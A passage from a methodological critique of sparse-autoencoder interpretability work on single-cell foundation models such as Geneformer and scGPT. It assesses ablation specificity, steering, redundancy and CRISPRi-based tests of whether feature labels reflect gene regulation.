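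A feature's top genes also depend on which genes the model receives. Claye and colleagues trained SAEs on two collections of immune cells and matched features that had similar directions. The scGPT inputs for the two collections had only 250 genes in common. In one matched pair, the two top-ten lists shared no genes, although the genes belonged to the same family. Comparing only the gene lists would have made these features look unrelated.

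### What the immunologist found

An immunologist then tried to interpret 20 random features and 20 random neurons from each of the two models, without knowing which were which. For each, the immunologist saw the genes from the replacement test and the ten most active cells. Features were easier to interpret than neurons in both models, but nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an enrichment test on the same genes. With 20 features per model, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With only one expert, the study could not measure how far experts would agree.

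Four features with both kinds of label show what the expert added.

| Feature | Immunologist's label | Enrichment label |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT 28 | Terminal differentiation of keratinised squamous epithelia | Keratinocyte differentiation |
| scGPT 31 | Presentation of exogenous peptides by myeloid antigen-presenting cells | Antigen processing and presentation of exogenous peptide antigen |
| scVI 9 | Activated antigen-presenting cells | Positive regulation of canonical NF-κB signalling |
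| scVI 13 | Plasmacytoid dendritic cells | Positive regulation of immune response |

The immunologist's labels nearly agree with the Gene Ontology labels for the two scGPT features. For the scVI features, the immunologist named a kind of cell in both cases, which the Gene Ontology's list of processes could not supply. Gaps in that list also limit the enrichment test, because it has no entry for 270 of scGPT's 1,200 genes or for 5,113 of scVI's 8,000.

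The ten main genes for scVI 9 include *HBA2*, which encodes part of haemoglobin, and *ALB*, which encodes a protein made by the liver. Neither belongs in an antigen-presenting cell. Their scores may be accurate, because changing the two genes' values in the input lowers the activation. The most likely explanation is that the model is sensitive to stray RNA from other cells. A gene can cause a feature's activation inside a model without taking part in the process that the label names.

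### Removing a feature from Geneformer

A feature can carry information that the model never uses. Claye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on scGPT's features, and these identified seven cell types with 86% accuracy, compared with 87% for the raw neurons. This shows that the features contain information about cell type, but not that scGPT uses them, because the classifier is a separate program.

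Kendiukhov tested use by ablation, which means setting a feature to zero and measuring what changes. He chose 50 richly annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer. For each, he set the activation to zero in 200 cells, let the remaining layers run, and recorded the change in the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities for each gene. He called the genes that match a feature's annotation its targets and calculated

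$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|\text{average change at target genes}|}{|\text{average change at all other genes}|}.$$

The median over the 50 features was 2.36, with 30 features above 2 and six above 10. The average change in logits was −0.116 at target genes and −0.005 elsewhere. If these logits are for the gene present at each position, a fall of 0.116 lowers the odds that the model gives the correct gene by about 11%.

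The specificity ratio does not measure how much a feature matters. Removing feature 2035, labelled as negative regulation of cell differentiation, changed the logits by −0.208 at its targets and +0.002 elsewhere. Its ratio of 114.5 was the highest because the change elsewhere, which is the denominator, was almost zero. Removing feature 1023, labelled "mitotic spindle microtubules", lowered the logits at its targets by 2.799, over 13 times as much, but its ratio was only 7.6.

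Feature 4516 has the same label as feature 1023, yet removing it raised the logits at its targets by 0.672. Feature 1023 raises the predictions at spindle genes, while feature 4516 lowers them. Their shared label does not show this difference because it comes from ranked genes.

### Is a ratio above 1 built in?

The target genes come from the annotation, which is based on the genes where the feature is most active. Setting a feature to zero has no direct effect at positions where it is already zero. A feature that influences the output at all should therefore tend to have more effect at its targets than elsewhere.

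Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit by 1 wherever the feature was active and has no effect elsewhere. If it was active at 20% of target positions and 2% of the rest, its specificity is $0.20/0.02=10$. This ratio depends only on where the feature was active, which the ranking had already established. A median specificity of 2.36 is unremarkable by comparison.

The formula has another bias. It averages the changes before removing their signs, so rises and falls cancel, and they cancel more completely over a large group of genes than over a small one. If the changes were independent random noise around zero, the median ratio would be

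$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of other positions}}{\text{number of target positions}}}.$$

With 200 target positions out of 2,000, this is 3. Noise is not the whole explanation, because it would raise and lower the logits at the targets about equally often, and removal lowered them for nine of the ten features with the highest specificity.

The methods section also describes replacing the model's whole internal state with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the chosen feature. At layer 11 the reconstruction misses 18% of the variance. Kendiukhov does not specify whether the comparison run used the reconstruction too. If not, the measured changes reflect both the loss of the feature and the SAE's reconstruction errors.

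A stronger test would subtract only the feature's contribution and measure the change only at positions where the feature had been inactive. Any change there must have come from other genes through the attention steps. If it were larger at target genes than at others, the model would be using the feature to predict related genes, and the labelling method could not explain the result. Another check would compare genes inside and outside the labelled set, matched for activation.

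The 2.36 is therefore good evidence that these features affect Geneformer's output, but weak evidence that the labels describe their role. It applies only to richly annotated features, since Kendiukhov tested no others.

### The scGPT result

The same test at layer 7 of scGPT gave a median of 0.98 and a mean of 1.02, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes these results to placeholder data. He had not kept the original expression values, so he set every gene in every cell to 1.0, which he expects understated the true specificity.

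The explanation is plausible. No real cell expresses all its genes equally, and a feature that depends on expression levels may not be active at its usual genes in such an input. Ratios so close to 1 also suggest that removing a feature shifted the logits by about the same amount everywhere. But the run cannot distinguish an effect of the placeholder values from a real difference between the models. Until someone repeats it with measured expression, we can conclude little from it about scGPT's features.

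### When features overlap

Removing one feature could understate its role if another feature can replace it. Kendiukhov tested eight groups of three related features in Geneformer, removing them singly, in pairs and all together. He measured effects at layer 17 as $d$, the change in a later feature's average activation divided by its standard deviation, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

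$$R=\frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}.$$

The average was 0.59 for three features from the same pathway and 0.74 for pairs. Kendiukhov interprets these values as deep redundancy, with each feature holding a copy of the same information. But if any one of three features were enough on its own, removing one would have no effect and removing all three would have a large one, so $R$ would be far above 1. That happened in only 7 of 5,000 cases.

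A chain of features would explain the numbers better. Each group took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11. If the layer-0 feature activates the layer-5 feature, which activates the layer-11 feature, then removing any of them breaks the same chain. If removing one has an effect of 1, removing all three also has an effect of 1, and $R$ is one third. The experiment therefore gives little sign of hidden substitutes, but it was poorly suited to finding them. Two features with the same label in the same layer, such as 1023 and 4516, would make a better test.

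### Turning a feature up

Steering changes a feature's activation without removing it. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov used

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(\alpha-1)\,a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the internal state, $a_j$ the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_j$ its decoder direction. Setting $\alpha=5$ makes the activation five times as large, and $\alpha=0$ would remove the feature without adding any reconstruction error.

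One study steered 14 features that were all more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. If a label such as "mature immune cell" also described how the model uses these features, amplifying them in immature cells should make the predictions look more mature. In most cases, it made the predictions look less mature.

| Layer | Features | Average shift towards maturity | Average shift away from it |
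|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 17 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Nine of the 14 features moved the predictions away from the state in which they are most active. Names based on their top cells would have accurately described when these features are active but misled readers about their effect.

Kendiukhov emphasises that the layer-17 features moved every cell towards maturity, but even a random direction would probably move nearly all cells the same way. Layer 17 is the last layer, so the change passes only through the output stage and alters the logits in nearly the same way in every cell. Three random directions would all point towards maturity one time in eight. The shifts were also tiny, at most about 0.003 in a difference between cosine similarities. Steering with random directions of the same length would show whether the labelled features have a different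 effect from random ones.

Researchers have steered AIDO.Cell as well. Yanovsky (2026), in *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*, reports that amplifying and suppressing single features have symmetric effects. For small changes, symmetry follows from calculus. If $f$ is the model's output and $J$ its matrix of derivatives, then

$$f(\mathbf{x}\pm\varepsilon\mathbf{d})-f(\mathbf{x})\approx\pm\,\varepsilon J\mathbf{d}$$

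for any direction $\mathbf{d}$, labelled or not. Symmetry shows that the steering is well behaved. Evidence for a label has to come from which genes change, and from whether they change more than they do under an unrelated feature. *Project overview* gives the longer-term aim as predicting how cells respond to perturbations, which would also require comparing steered outputs with cells that researchers have actually perturbed.

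Steering can also test labels for technical effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that intervening on features reduced unwanted technical differences while preserving the main biological signal. The preprint called the features "causally related" to the models' behaviour, and the later workshop version calls them "functionally related". If removing a feature labelled "sequencing method" makes cells sequenced by different methods look more alike, and removing other features does not, the result supports both the label and the claim that the feature affects the output.

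### Silencing genes in living cells

A feature may not reflect how cells work even if the model uses it as its label suggests. Geneformer learns to fill in missing genes, and it can do this using only which genes tend to appear together, called co-expression. Two genes can be co-expressed because one controls the other, because a third gene controls both, or because both are active in the same kind of cell.

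Kendiukhov looked for evidence that Geneformer had learned which genes regulate which others, using data from CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which silences a chosen gene by blocking its transcription. He ran the model on K562 cells in which an earlier experiment had silenced one of 100 genes, with 20 cells per gene, and compared their layer-11 features with those from untreated cells. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. For each of these, he tested whether the top genes of the features that changed overlapped the factor's known targets.

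| SAE training data | Layer | Factors with a matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| K562 cells | 11 | 3 of 48 (6.2%) |
| K562 and Tabula Sapiens cells | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| K562 and Tabula Sapiens cells | 5 | 4 of 48 (8.3%) |
| K562 and Tabula Sapiens cells | 11 | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |
| K562 and Tabula Sapiens cells | 17 | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |

He had set a goal of 30%. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 silenced genes, with an average of 2.5 features per gene, but the changes almost never matched the known targets.

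The 92 is easy to overrate. The model's input was the cells' expression after the silencing had taken effect, so the model did not have to predict what silencing would do. A changed input will usually change some features. Each comparison also involved some 40,000 positions from only 20 cells, and positions in the same cell are not independent, so ordinary differences between cells can look significant. Testing sets of 20 untreated cells in the same way would show how many features change without silencing.

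The few matches could be luck. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, two or three of the 48 would pass. The two layer-11 SAEs also had no matched factors in common. MAX, PHB2 and SRF matched with K562 training, and ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB matched with the mixed training.

### What the failure can and cannot establish

Training the SAE on more varied cells barely helped, so Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is the bottleneck. But both versions of the SAE used the same silenced cells and database, so a weakness in the cells or the database would have limited both.

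TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. If silencing a factor changes a feature whose top genes are real targets missing from TRRUST, the result counts as a failure. A recorded target may also be real in another cell type but inactive in K562 cells. The simplest control is to check whether each factor's recorded targets changed in the measured expression of the silenced cells. If they did not, no feature could have passed, so that factor's result is not evidence about Geneformer.

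The test also requires a factor's targets to be concentrated among the top 20 genes of the few features that change. A model could fail the test even if it represents the same relationship across many features, each with one or two of the targets.

In a larger check that did not rely on TRRUST, Kendiukhov used the effects of features on one another to predict how silencing one gene would change another, then compared the predictions for 282,250 gene pairs with CRISPRi measurements. The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, and the correlation between the predicted and measured effect sizes was 0.038. For 36 of the 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets were significantly more likely to respond, but chance alone would give about 30 at the uncorrected cutoff of 0.05.

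Even the 56.4% may be no better than chance. In the main Geneformer experiment, about 80% of the effects between features had the same sign. If 80% of the gene predictions had one sign and 60% of the measured changes shared it, predictions unrelated to the measurements would be right $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=56\%$ of the time. Shuffling the gene pairs would give the correct baseline.

These results give no good reason to think that a feature's label describes which genes control which, but they do not prove that Geneformer contains no information about regulation. The direct comparison with CRISPRi is the more persuasive of the two results because it does not depend on an incomplete database.

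### Highly connected features without labels

Researchers who study only labelled features can also miss much of what the model does. Kendiukhov first traced effects from 30 richly annotated features in each of four layers. He later did the same for 4,065 layer-5 features, all but the most rarely active, and counted the features that changed at layers 6, 11 and 17. Of the 20 features with the most effects, 8 had no annotation. The earlier selection could not have included feature 4518, which ranked third and affected 1,951 later features.

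The 40% should be compared with the 46.2% of all 4,065 features that lack an annotation. He instead presents it as a sharp contrast with the overall annotation rate of 53.8%. At the 46.2% rate, a random 20 features would include about nine without an annotation, so the most connected features are no less likely to have a label than the rest. The paper's analysis of the top 20 and top 100 also finds no link between annotation and connectedness.

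The average number of effects per layer was also similar. The 30 selected features at layer 5 averaged 1,389 effects each over 12 later layers, or 116 per layer. The full set averaged 343 over three layers, or 114 per layer, though with fewer cells. (The later paper gives 1,737 for the selected features, which is the total for 120 features divided by 30.) Selecting only labelled features leaves out nearly half of the layer's features, including some of the most connected, but the evidence does not show that the omitted features are more important.

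A high count also does not show that a feature is important. Removing a feature that is often or strongly active will change many others, whatever it represents, and a change in later features need not alter the model's predictions. It is also unclear what the unlabelled features represent. Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of unlabelled features in four layers tended to be active together with labelled ones, but he notes that his groups were so large that almost any feature would have belonged to one.

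### The case that the features hold real biology

Kendiukhov argues that both models have learned organised biological knowledge, including which genes work in the same pathway and which proteins interact, but very little about which genes control which.

The best argument for this is that neither Geneformer nor the SAEs were trained on gene sets. Grouping layer-0 features by how often they were active at the same positions produced six groups, identifiable with cell division, immune signalling, metabolism, protein synthesis, protein quality control, and cell structure and adhesion. Biologists had drawn similar boundaries between these functions from other evidence.

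Geneformer and scGPT also agree to some extent. Kendiukhov recorded the labels of each pair of features in which removing one changed the other. He found 1,142 pairs of labels in both models, compared with about 107 when he shuffled the labels. Some of these pairs are less informative, such as "cholesterol biosynthesis" affecting "sterol biosynthesis", where the two labels describe nearly the same process.

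A model of co-expression should produce both results. Genes in a pathway often rise and fall together, so a network that learns these patterns will recover many pathways, and two networks trained on similar data will recover many of the same ones. This is real knowledge about cells, and it can help biologists find genes that belong together. Kendiukhov suggests that models may need training on perturbation results to learn about control as well.

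### One label at four strengths

Feature 3717 at layer 0 of Geneformer, with the label "cell cycle (G2/M)", could support four different statements.

| Claim | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | In K562 cells, the genes where the feature is most active on average include several with roles in cell division | The gene ranking and enrichment test support it |
| Cause | Raising the expression of G2/M genes makes the feature more active | Requires changing those genes in the input |
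| Use | Geneformer relies on the feature to predict G2/M genes | Partial: removing the feature lowers the activation of a later feature labelled "Kinetochore", but the test on gene predictions covered only layer 11 |
| Biology | The feature's top genes control a cell's entry into division | Requires experiments on cells |

The last statement is true of *CDK1*, one of the feature's top genes. Biologists established this through experiments on cells, independently of Geneformer.
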